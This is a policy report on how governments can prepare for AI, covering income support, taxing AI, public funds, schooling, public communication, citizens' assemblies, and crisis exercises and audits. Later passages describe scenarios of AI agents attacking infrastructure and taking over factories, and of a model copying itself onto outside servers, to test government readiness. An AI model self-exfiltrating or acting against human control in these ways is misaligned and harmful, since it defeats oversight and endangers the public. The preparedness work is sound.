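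Other American trials paid less and found smaller effects on work, or none. New mothers who received $333 a month were no less likely to have a job than those who received $20. Payments averaging $450 a month in Compton, California, moderately reduced recipients' other income. *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024), a review of the American pilots, concludes that they support neither the strongest advocates nor the strongest critics, and that payments lasting nine to 36 months did not transform recipients' lives.

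These results are more useful for planning the transition than for planning a world with little paid work. While employers still need people, it is a drawback if a payment reduces work, though the trial suggests a moderate one. If AI did nearly all the work, it would hardly matter whether people worked one or two hours less. Nobody has tested what happens when a whole town stops working and expects never to start again, and the trials could not show whether landlords would raise rents if everyone received the money.

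The trials also didn't test how a government would fund the payments, which is the hardest part. Giving $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, close to half of what the federal government spends. A government doesn't need to decide now whether to do this to build a system that could pay every resident within weeks, which would also be useful after a pandemic or a banking failure.

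### Why the tax base shrinks

Many governments expect growth from AI to help pay for such programmes. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, point out that most rich countries tax income from labour significantly more heavily than income from capital. If income moves from wages to profits, tax revenue can fall even as the economy grows. For example, if wages fell from 60% to 40% of national income, a 25% tax on wages would raise 10% of national income instead of 15%. The economy would have to grow by half for the tax to raise as much money as before, and more people would need help.

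Extending the earlier example shows how quickly this gets worse. Suppose workers pay an average of 25% of their wages in tax, and the government wants to cover both the new payments and the lost tax revenue by taxing the remaining wages.

| | 3% lose their work | 30% lose their work |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of half the lost wages | £15.75 billion | £157.5 billion |
| Tax lost on those wages | £7.9 billion | £78.8 billion |
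| Wages still being earned | £1,018.5 billion | £735 billion |
| Extra tax needed on those wages | 2.3 percentage points | 32 percentage points |

If ten times as many people lose their jobs, the tax rate has to rise by about fourteen times as much, because there are fewer wages left to tax. Few voters would accept paying 57% of their wages in tax while the owners of AI companies paid the old rates. A government can leave its tax system alone if it expects only small job losses, but large losses require a different source of revenue.

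Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing what people spend, at least until AI systems use most of the economy's resources themselves. They show that a constant tax on consumption at rate *c* has the same effect as a tax on wages, plus a one-off tax on existing wealth, at the rate

*t* = *c* / (1 + *c*)

A 25% consumption tax therefore works like a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth. A shareholder who earns no wages still pays it whenever they buy something. Poor people spend a larger share of their income, so the tax alone would take a larger share from them, but Korinek and Lockwood argue that an equal payment to everyone reverses this. If each person receives £10,000, someone who buys £20,000 of goods pays £5,000 in tax and comes out £5,000 ahead, while someone who buys £200,000 of goods pays £50,000 and ends up £40,000 behind.

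Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but the company had no input into the analysis, according to a disclosure note in Korinek and Lockwood's paper. AI companies would probably prefer a tax on consumer spending to one on data centres, but the argument for taxing spending is also standard economics. Taxing the ordinary return on investment discourages useful investment, whereas taxing *rents*, meaning profits above what was needed to attract the investment, does not. The two are hard to tell apart because an AI company's huge profit might be a reward for a huge risk.

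Growiec and colleagues put more weight on taxing capital, including chips and robots. They argue that if the owners of equipment end up with nearly all income, only policies that reach this income will reduce inequality much. The main objection is that owners can move capital abroad, and Growiec and colleagues accept that capital taxes would often need international cooperation. Britain, for instance, could not easily tax profits that an American company keeps in California, but it could tax the company's sales to British customers. This is a considerable advantage of sales and consumption taxes for countries without large AI companies of their own.

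American politicians and executives have suggested several taxes on AI use. Many of them count *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The investor Mark Cuban floated a federal charge per token, and Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, proposed a token tax to help displaced workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) sets out four objections by the writer Dave Friedman:

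- A token is an accounting unit with no fixed value.
- Companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could shrink the count.
- Prices per token have fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge soon becomes either crushing or trivial.
- A tax on domestic providers favours foreign ones.

A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids the first three problems, and collecting it from foreign companies that sell to domestic customers deals with the fourth. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, with the money reserved for displaced workers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, proposes a three-stage audit to enforce them. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business customers, because taxing AI that firms use to make other things raises costs at each later stage of production.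 But that exemption would also cover a law firm that replaces its clerks with AI. A token tax could help for some years, although Growiec and colleagues expect most income to go eventually to the owners of hardware rather than software.

Amodei has suggested a 3% levy on revenue from the use of models. Raising the £15.75 billion in the example would require £525 billion of such revenue a year, so the levy could pay for retraining in a mild disruption but not for a basic income. According to Fortune (2026), he has also said that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a basic income, and Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on economic policy. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share but isn't ready to advocate specific policies for the most severe case.

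OpenAI has likewise proposed moving taxes from labour to capital, in a paper that Angelo (2026) says puts in writing Altman's wish to tax AI's winners. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. Critics told Goldman (2026) that the proposals were a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company can gain goodwill by endorsing a tax that no legislature is about to pass, so officials should judge the proposals on their merits and ask both companies which specific bill they would support this year.

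### Public ownership

A government can also get part of AI's profits by owning part of the companies. A *sovereign wealth fund* invests public money and uses the returns for public spending or payments to citizens. Alaska's fund, built from oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,606 in 2019. *Universal basic capital* gives people the shares themselves, or a right to the income from them. Growiec and colleagues would not let people sell these holdings, because many would sell when they needed cash and the rich would end up owning the shares again.

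Korinek and Lockwood see such holdings as insurance. If AI takes over most work, the shares gain value as revenue from taxes on wages falls. The returns are modest if AI disappoints, but taxes on wages still pay for public services. This also answers the objection that AI shares may already be too expensive, since people buy insurance to limit a loss, without expecting to profit.

A bigger problem is how large the fund would have to be. To pay 50 million adults £1,000 a year from a 4% return, it would need £1.25 trillion, more than a year's wages for all 30 million workers in the example. A government that starts now with a few billion will have very little to distribute by 2030. Personal accounts would also hold little by then. The United States has begun putting $1,000 into investment accounts for newborn children, and Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to adults. At 5% a year, $1,000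 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would do nothing for people who lose their jobs soon.

A tax that companies pay in shares would build a fund faster. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, which would give the public shares in the companies that make generative AI. The tax office would not have to value private companies, because a 2% stake is 2% at any valuation. Companies might move abroad to avoid the tax. One response, which Growiec and colleagues take from another proposal, is to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country instead of where its headquarters are. OpenAI has suggested a national fund partly financed by AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). The amount they contribute matters more than the principle, and it may be small if contributions are voluntary.

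Ownership also gives the government a conflict of interest. If the treasury owns a tenth of an AI company, it loses money whenever officials block one of that company's models. A fund can reduce the conflict by holding small stakes across the whole stock market, including foreign companies, and by using managers whom ministers can't instruct. Such broad holdings would limit the fund's losses if today's leading AI companies fail, though the fund would also gain less if they succeed.

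The government can pass a law to govern the fund and set up its independent management at little cost, and these steps are easier to agree on before the fund holds enough money to fight over. It can wait for better evidence before deciding how much to put in.

### Schools and adult training

A child who starts school in 2026 will look for work around 2040, and nobody knows which jobs will need people then. Most national programmes so far teach pupils to use and understand AI. Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025. Estonia began its AI Leap programme at the same time, to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils access to AI tools and train their teachers. Both are too new for anyone to know whether they help pupils find work.

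There is better evidence on how AI affects learning. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, those given an ordinary chatbot for maths practice solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now old, but pupils could be even more tempted to skip the thinking with a better model. An education ministry that buys chatbots for every school should therefore specify how they respond to homework questions, and test how pupils do without the chatbots.

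Schools can prepare students for an uncertain labour market by delaying specialisation. A 16-year-old who can write, calculate and judge evidence has a better chance of learning a new job than one who trains only in one kind of office software and so depends on a single occupation. If paid work becomes scarce, schooling will also need to benefit people who never use it to earn a living.

Adult programmes have mostly offered short courses in using AI. In January 2026 Britain's government set a target of giving 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030, with free courses in tasks such as drafting text. Such courses are cheap and may make people more productive in their current jobs. But Hyman and colleagues found in their retraining study that people from exposed occupations gained mainly by moving to less exposed work, and short courses in using AI won't do much to help them make that move.

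When a course has more applicants than places, a government can test whether it works by drawing lots for the places and comparing the pay of winners and losers in tax records over the next two years. The number of people who finish the course doesn't show this. The test costs very little if the ministry decides on it before the course begins, and the results would arrive in time to close the courses that didn't help.

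## Informing the public and hearing from it

Wage insurance and emergency payments help only people who know about them and trust the office that runs them. A government needs to tell people what experts know about AI, teach them to use and question it, and give them a say in what the government does. Ministries often do one of these and assume they have done the others. For example, a ministry might offer a free course in drafting emails with a chatbot but never warn people about AI-assisted fraud, or publish a warning without asking people what they want done about it.

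### What to say when experts disagree

Many officials fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total, some readers saw only a figure and others also saw how uncertain it was. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of numbers. Officials are therefore less likely to lose trust by writing "between 3% and 7%" than "about 5%, but this is uncertain".

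Disagreement between experts is harder to present to the public than error ranges or probabilities. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that error ranges and probabilities did no harm, but that people often reacted badly to experts contradicting each other. Much of the uncertainty about AI comes from this kind of disagreement. A government can't hide it, because the experts argue in public, but it can explain what they disagree about. Bengio and colleagues, for example, explain that shortages of data or energy could slow AI down, and that AI could speed up if it begins to accelerate AI research. Readers who know this can make sense of later news about shortages or about AI's role in research.

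Words such as "likely" need a number beside them. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of the UN climate panel's summaries took "very likely", which the panel defines as at least 90%, to mean a much lower probability. Printing the number next to the word brought readers' interpretations closer to the panel's definition.

A short official statement using the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might read:

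> Experts estimate about a one in five chance that by 2039 AI will do nearly all office work better than most professionals. Their estimates vary widely, mainly because they disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development. We are testing new models and preparing payments for people who lose their jobs. You do not need to do anything now. We will update this statement on 1 March.

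The sentence about doing nothing is useful, because people who hear a warning without advice have to guess.

It also matters who informs the public. In a Swiss survey of 734 people, 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A university centre ran the survey and only about a tenth of the people it contacted replied, so the gap may be exaggerated. Even so, it seems sensible for scientists to present the evidence and for ministers to explain their decisions.

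### False reassurance, and alarm without advice

Britain has tried to reassure the public about a risk before. In 1990, as a new cattle disease spread, the agriculture minister fed his daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably infected people. An official inquiry later concluded that ministers had not lied, because they believed the risk was remote, but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake.

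Experiments on vaccine messaging support the same conclusion. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) showed over 13,000 Americans and Danes different messages about a covid vaccine. Open discussion of its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

In October 2026 Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, said AI would not displace public servants and urged AI's critics to focus on the positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). A government can promise, as an employer, not to dismiss its staff because of AI, but a forecast that AI will not displace them is much less certain. The public may not notice the difference until hiring slows. Martin could have avoided this ambiguity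 by saying which he meant and how long any promise would last.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 studies and found that frightening messages change people's behaviour, and change it more when they also tell people that they can protect themselves.

On 30 November Andy Burnham told MPs that AI was at a tipping point. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that two days later his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks. The advice was practical and came quickly, but it was incomplete. Two accounts can fail together if both brands belong to the same banking group, and some people struggle to open even one. A minister has no room for these details in an interview.

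### A booklet for every household

In November 2024, Sweden's civil contingencies agency began sending a 32-page booklet, *In case of crisis or war*, to more than five million households. An edition in 2018 was the first in over half a century. The agency asks people to be able to manage at home for at least a week, and lists the water, food, warmth and means of payment they will need. The booklet explains the warning signals, how to find a shelter, how to stop heavy bleeding and how to talk to children about war. The agency also tells readers in advance that any report of Sweden giving up resistance is false, which would be far harder to establish after an invader had taken over a television station.

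Much of this would also help in an AI emergency, because a household without power needs the same things whatever caused the outage. An AI edition would need a few extra pages, and the table outlines what they might contain.

| Situation | What a household can do | What the government needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Banking apps stop working | Keep a week's cash and an account with a second banking group | An agreement with banks and shops on how to keep trading |
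| Phones and internet fail | Keep a battery radio | Fixed frequencies and times for bulletins |
| A relative's voice on the phone begs for money | Hang up and ring back on a number you already have | One number for reporting fraud |
| A video shows a minister ordering people to leave a city | Check the radio and one official website before moving | A short list of channels that officials always use |
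| A benefit payment doesn't arrive | Keep a paper copy of your last award letter | Staff who can make payments by hand |
| A computer refuses your claim | Ask for a person to review the decision | Trained reviewers and a deadline |

The last column is a reason to start writing the booklet early, because officials who can't fill in the emergency radio frequency will learn that their own plans have a gap.

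The table should leave out dangers that households can do nothing about, such as a model that copies itself to foreign servers. The booklet should admit that households can't act on these dangers and explain who is responsible for stopping them.

Cost is not a major obstacle to sending every household a booklet. In 2016 the British government spent £9.3 million, or about 34p per home, on producing a leaflet about EU membership and sending it to 27 million homes. But that leaflet argued for one side of a referendum, and opponents called it propaganda at public expense. To avoid the same criticism, a preparedness booklet should leave out the government's AI achievements. The publisher should also survey households before and after delivery to find out how many have a week's water, rather than how many remember the booklet.

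### Publishing warnings, or keeping them secret

Burnham published the AI Security Institute's warning letter and wrote to the Liaison Committee of MPs the same evening (Burnham 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants other countries to accept four guardrails, one of which is that governments and the public learn about AI's risks and developers report incidents quickly.

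The Trump administration, by contrast, was still refusing in early November to release information about its framework for testing frontier models. There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. Test questions about pathogens could help terrorists, and a company that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass. But these reasons don't apply to which agencies do the testing, how long they have, how many models they have reviewed or what happens when a model fails. Without those facts, the public can't tell whether the reviews are thorough, and Congress can't judge whether the testers need more money.

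Secrecy also lets rumours spread, as happened when officials warned about weaknesses in encryption without naming the systems affected. A simple rule would give the government, say, 30 days to publish any formal warning about AI that its leader receives. Officials could remove passages that would help attackers, but an independent reviewer would check each cut.

### Teaching people to use and question AI

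Finland has the best-known public course on AI. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a technology company, launched *Elements of AI* in 2018 to teach 1% of Finns the basics. The course is free and online, and it requires no programming. It reached its target within months, and over a million people around the world have since signed up, a large number for a course that covers probability and neural networks. But sign-ups don't show how many people finished the course or whether it helped them make better decisions. The original material also predates ChatGPT, so it is better at explaining how a system learns from data than when to distrust a fluent answer.

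In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended a national AI literacy campaign, according to The Echo's *‘Immediate, co-ordinated’ approach to AI needed across government*. NESC, a council that advises the Irish government, wants the country to treat AI literacy as national infrastructure. A course on using chatbots would be too narrow, because people also need to know about AI that others use on them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of British MPs and peers, warns that people often don't know when AI is affecting them. Someone whose employer uses software to pick staff for disciplinary action needs to know how to challenge it, even if they never use a chatbot.

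When AI companies help teach the public about AI, their promotion can easily pass for education. Google and Microsoft are among the British government's partners in its plan to teach 10 million workers basic AI skills. Both know their products well, but they also gain customers from the training. The government could keep their practical lessons and pay a university or library service to write the parts on errors, privacy and when to avoid AI.

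There is better evidence on media literacy, the ability to judge whether news and other information can be trusted. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave people a short list of tips for spotting false news. Americans became about 27% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and educated Indians about 18% better, but the tips had no measurable effect in a mostly rural Indian sample. Some of the tips, such as looking for odd formatting, are much less useful now that AI can produce polished fakes.

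*Lateral reading* means leaving a web page to look it up in other sources. It should stay useful as fakes become more convincing, because it doesn't depend on how they look. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) tested it with 499 American high-school students. Those who had six lessons in it improved more at judging websites than those who had ordinary classes.

Teaching people to spot misinformation can make them too suspicious. In experiments with over 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that common measures against misinformation, including media-literacy tips, also made people doubt true statements. That would be dangerous in an emergency, when officials need people to believe genuine warnings. Courses should therefore test pupils on true items as well as false ones, and mark them down for rejecting true items as well as for accepting false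 ones.

### When a chatbot gives the official answer

People increasingly ask a chatbot instead of checking the official website. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

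Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey in which 12% of American adults had used AI to find out how to vote or planned to. If each of them asked one question and 10% of the answers were wrong, about 3 million adults would get bad information. This estimate is rough, because many people check elsewhere and some errors are harmless, but 3 million is a large number when a few thousand votes can decide an election.

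Governments have made the same mistake. In 2024 The Markup, a news site, found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. A citizens' assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia nevertheless proposed a chatbot in June 2026 as the central contact for questions about long-term care, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026). The assembly also wanted people to be able to submit applications through it, so a wrong answer could cost a family money.

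A government can limit the damage from chatbots' wrong answers about its rules by putting each rule on one dated page that software can read easily. It can also ask the main chatbots a few hundred questions every month and publish their error rates. It can promise that nobody will lose a benefit or pay a fine for following a wrong answer from its own chatbot, which would give the ministry a strong reason to fix mistakes.

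### What surveys can and can't settle

Surveys are the cheapest way to hear from the public. Labow reports that in the same September survey, of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. Only 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well.

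*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half thought promoting innovation was that important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China.

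A minister can learn from these figures what people care about, but not which policy to choose. Almost anyone will support human control if the question mentions no drawback. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge different proposals. Pollsters could learn more by including a trade-off, such as asking whether people would accept a six-month delay to a model that might help find new medicines. Many people would still answer without having thought about the question. In the Swiss survey, 27% didn't know who should have the main responsibility for governing AI.

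### How a citizens' assembly works

In a *citizens' assembly*, organisers choose ordinary people by lot and give them time to think about a problem. The members hear and question experts, discuss the problem and write recommendations. The EPFL AI Center followed these steps in November 2025, when it ran a Swiss assembly in Lausanne with the University of Geneva.

The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who answered the survey, 177 were willing to give up four days. University graduates made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, while people on the political right made up 11% of respondents and 7% of volunteers. The organisers partly corrected this by choosing the 40 members through a *weighted lottery*, which gives people from underrepresented groups a better chance of being chosen. Weighting can't correct for everything, because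 someone willing to spend two weekends on AI may differ from neighbours of the same age, sex and education.

On the first weekend, the members heard from experts and two national politicians, and grouped their concerns into eight issues. On the second weekend, they narrowed these to five, split into groups and drafted proposals. The whole assembly then debated the proposals, voted on them where necessary and edited them. They agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

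Members rated the organisers as very neutral, giving EPFL 9.8 out of 11. But an EPFL professor was a main speaker on both days of the first weekend, and one proposal was for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. Members also left with a more favourable view of AI. A host with less to gain would have been easier to trust, though none of this means that anyone steered the members.

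It is also hard to know whether the discussions or something in the news changed participants' minds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab addresses this in its *deliberative polls*, which measure people's opinions after they have heard evidence and discussed it, without asking them to agree on recommendations. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 254 people who discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025 with 340 people who did not take part.

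In another Stanford poll a month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies were partners in the poll. Outside groups checked the briefing materials for balance, a sensible precaution since the companies sell such agents.

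### What became of the recommendations

Most of these exercises have changed little so far. The Swiss organisers describe their 20 proposals as a "working basis" for later debate, and no authority had promised to act on them. *Gen(Z)AI*, by Hayes, Linley-Mota and colleagues, reports that 100 people aged 17 to 23 met in four Canadian cities over seven months and agreed on 17 recommendations, each with at least 90% support. They wanted limits on addictive design and an independent body to enforce rules on chatbots. Two federal bills that might have put some of these ideas into law had already lapsed in January 2025. A 90% threshold shows politicians where agreement is strong, but it leaves out the contested questions on which they most need help.

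The French council on AI and digital technology (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique) opened an online consultation to everyone, received 6,122 replies and adopted the public's priorities for its own work, according to its *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* (2026). It could act quickly because it did not need anyone else's permission. The council acknowledges that the replies may be biased towards certain communities because people chose whether to take part.

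Taiwan is the most encouraging case. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about scam advertisements made with AI, then chose 447 people to discuss the ideas online in groups of ten. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, recalls that each person had to convince the other nine before an idea could go further. That summer the legislature passed a law requiring online platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The problem was narrow, most voters hated the scams, and the ministry that asked the question was also working on the law.

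In 2019 President Macron promised too much when he told a French climate assembly of 150 people that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". He later rejected or weakened many of them, and the members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10. A government would do better not to hold an assembly if it doesn't intend to act on the advice.

Ireland has a more modest and more reliable procedure. As its Citizens' Assembly describes it, a parliamentary committee usually examines the assembly's recommendations, and the government then says which it accepts and how it will carry them out. The recommendations aren't binding, but ministers must answer them. Ireland has not yet used the procedure for AI. The parliamentary committee on AI recommended an assembly in its first report and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’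 Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November the committee's vice-chair was still proposing one, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026).

Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that AI policy made without the public will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. That is a good reason to consult people, but citizens' assemblies don't suit every question. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, asks where they fit best. Forty people chosen by lot have no special ability to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen, but they are well placed to judge how much delay is worth accepting for more safety, or who should pay when AI eliminates jobs, because the answers depend on what people value.

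The remaining difficulty is that AI can change a good deal between the time a government invites people to a public panel and the time it replies to their advice. To respond faster, a government could choose a panel of several hundred people by lot now, teach them the basics and replace a third of them each year. When a trigger was met or a minister proposed an unusual emergency measure, forty of them could meet the following weekend, and the minister would have to answer their advice in writing within a month.

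## Testing plans with exercises, audits and readiness indexes

A government can have a household booklet, a benefits trigger and an emergency power on paper and still find in an emergency that nobody knows who should act. It can look for such failures beforehand using exercises, audits and readiness indexes. In an exercise, officials practise responding to an invented crisis. In an audit, someone checks the evidence that each part of a plan exists and works. A readiness index combines public statistics into a score for comparing countries. Exercises are best at exposing confusion among officials, while audits are best at finding missing staff, powers and equipment. Indexes are easy to consult but reveal the least about how a government would handle an emergency.

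### How a tabletop exercise runs

RAND has designed a series of *tabletop exercises*, or role-played crises, about AGI. Each takes two hours and players need no preparation, so busy officials are more likely to come and RAND can repeat the game with different people. A typical game goes like this:

1. Organisers write a scenario set 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that the rest of the world is much as it is today.
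2. Ten to 16 players take the roles of the US president's senior security officials, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser.
3. An expert briefs the players on the crisis. They discuss their options and agree on advice for the president.
4. The crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise again.
5. The players reconsider their first advice. In some games they also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.
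6. Analysts compare the notes from several games and publish an *after-action report*, which lists what players argued about and which capabilities and plans they lacked.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that used the same scenario. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

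The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan, but if AI agents were, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they wanted a faster way to trace AI attacks. They also supported some steps whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

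In all four games, players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk. But they didn't know which machines those were, whether the government could switch them off, or how to coordinate with the manufacturers, some of them foreign. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone networks that the response would rely on. Two groups could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

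Other scenarios exposed different gaps. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten games, with 119 players, about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create. The players most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. In another scenario, China announces a $200 billion AGI programme and an American company claims to have AGI already. According to Girven, who works on the games at RAND, players in six runs of this scenario needed a credible way to check technical claims, which is the job of bodies such as AISI and CAISI.

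Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND also ran 26 games about economic and social disruption, with players from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that players in nearly every game expected AGI to displace whole categories of workers too fast for existing safety nets. The conclusion was that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

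That near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. The 26 games used only two scenarios, and both began with AI disrupting the economy, so players could be expected to worry about jobs. Studies of actual employment have found much smaller effects so far. The games are more useful for identifying which payments and programmes a government could not start in time.

*Intelligence Rising* is a longer game in which players lead governments and AI companies over several years of AI progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games over four years, using a structured discussion with three senior facilitators who had watched many groups make similar mistakes. It concludes that AI races are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests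 are hard to reconcile with national ones. However, the game's rules partly determine how tempting it is to race, so these lessons may partly reflect its design.

### What exercises can and can't show

Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND had run 52 of them by October 2025 and has now run hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Running more games would not show how likely a robot insurgency is, because RAND chose the scenario. It also would not reliably show what a president would do, because players know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

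A single game can still reveal a gap. If senior officials can't name the law that lets them shut down a data centre, either the law doesn't exist or the people who would use it don't know about it. Either problem is worth fixing, however likely or unlikely the scenario is.

Exercises need players who know the government's powers and plans, however. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency games, only 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the same game. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts may list a power as missing when the government already has it, so officials should check any list of gaps against the law and existing plans before spending money to fill them.

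Players also ask for things without paying for them or finding out whether they work. Some players facing the rogue agents suggested electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario and give players some of the capabilities they lacked, such as rapid tracing of the attack. That would be a better test, especially if some groups got the new capabilities and others did not. With a handful of groups, though, only a large difference would stand out from ordinary variation between players.

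A tabletop exercise also can't show whether equipment works. Players may agree to call a cloud company at 3 a.m., but they won't know whether anybody answers until someone makes the call. A *drill* tests one such action, and a full-scale exercise tests many organisations at once. Britain's Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, simulated a pandemic over three main days with national, devolved and local bodies. The Cabinet Office used the initial findings in a March 2026 strategy and planned to publish a full report that winter, more than a year after the exercise. That is too slow for AI, so organisers could instead give ministers a two-page list of failures within a week.

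Most exercises also test one emergency at a time. According to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?*, British plans are largely out of date because they don't allow for emergencies that happen together or cause one another. An AI exercise could combine a cyberattack on the benefits system with a wave of layoffs, so players would have to decide which claims to handle first.

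The most common failure comes after the exercise, when governments do not fix the weaknesses it found. In 2016 Britain's Exercise Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic and found that the country could not cope with a severe one. The covid inquiry later found that the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by June 2020. In 2019 an American exercise called Crimson Contagion revealed confusion over which federal agency was in charge. Both exercises involved influenza rather than a coronavirus, but the weaknesses they revealed were still present when covid arrived.

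### What an AI audit should ask

Britain's main audit of its emergency plans is the National Capabilities Assessment. Officials compare the government's preparedness across 23 response capabilities with what the reasonable worst-case scenarios would require. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team challenged the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office is now dealing with what it calls "systemic findings" but has not published them.

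A challenge team inside government is much better than none, because a department that rates its own plans has a reason to be generous. But the team's members still work for the government whose plans they criticise, so the Cabinet Office is also setting up panels of outside experts to examine plans for the most severe crises. It ran a pilot in December 2025.

The method overlooks AI because auditors start from existing scenarios and will not check a capability that none of them requires. A similar audit of local emergency bodies covers cyberattacks, telecoms failures, floods and animal disease, among other things, but nothing specific to AI. Unless somebody adds a scenario in which a model has to be shut down, nobody will assess whether the government could shut one down.

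Auditors can check, for example, who would detect an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented servers, who would decide what to do, under which law, and within how many hours.

The developer or the cloud company would probably be the first to notice a problem. The auditor should ask what requires them to tell the government, which number they would call and who answers it at night.

Britain gives each kind of emergency a lead department. In a national power cut, for example, the energy department leads from assessment to recovery, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). For the largest crises, the Cabinet Office takes over. The UK Government told the covid inquiry that it had written a central plan for each catastrophic risk, which set out indicative thresholds for that handover and everyone's role. The government needs a similar plan for an escaped AI model, because the AI risk register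 belongs to the science department while AISI's testers now work at the centre of government. The auditor should ask for the names of the person who decides and their deputy.

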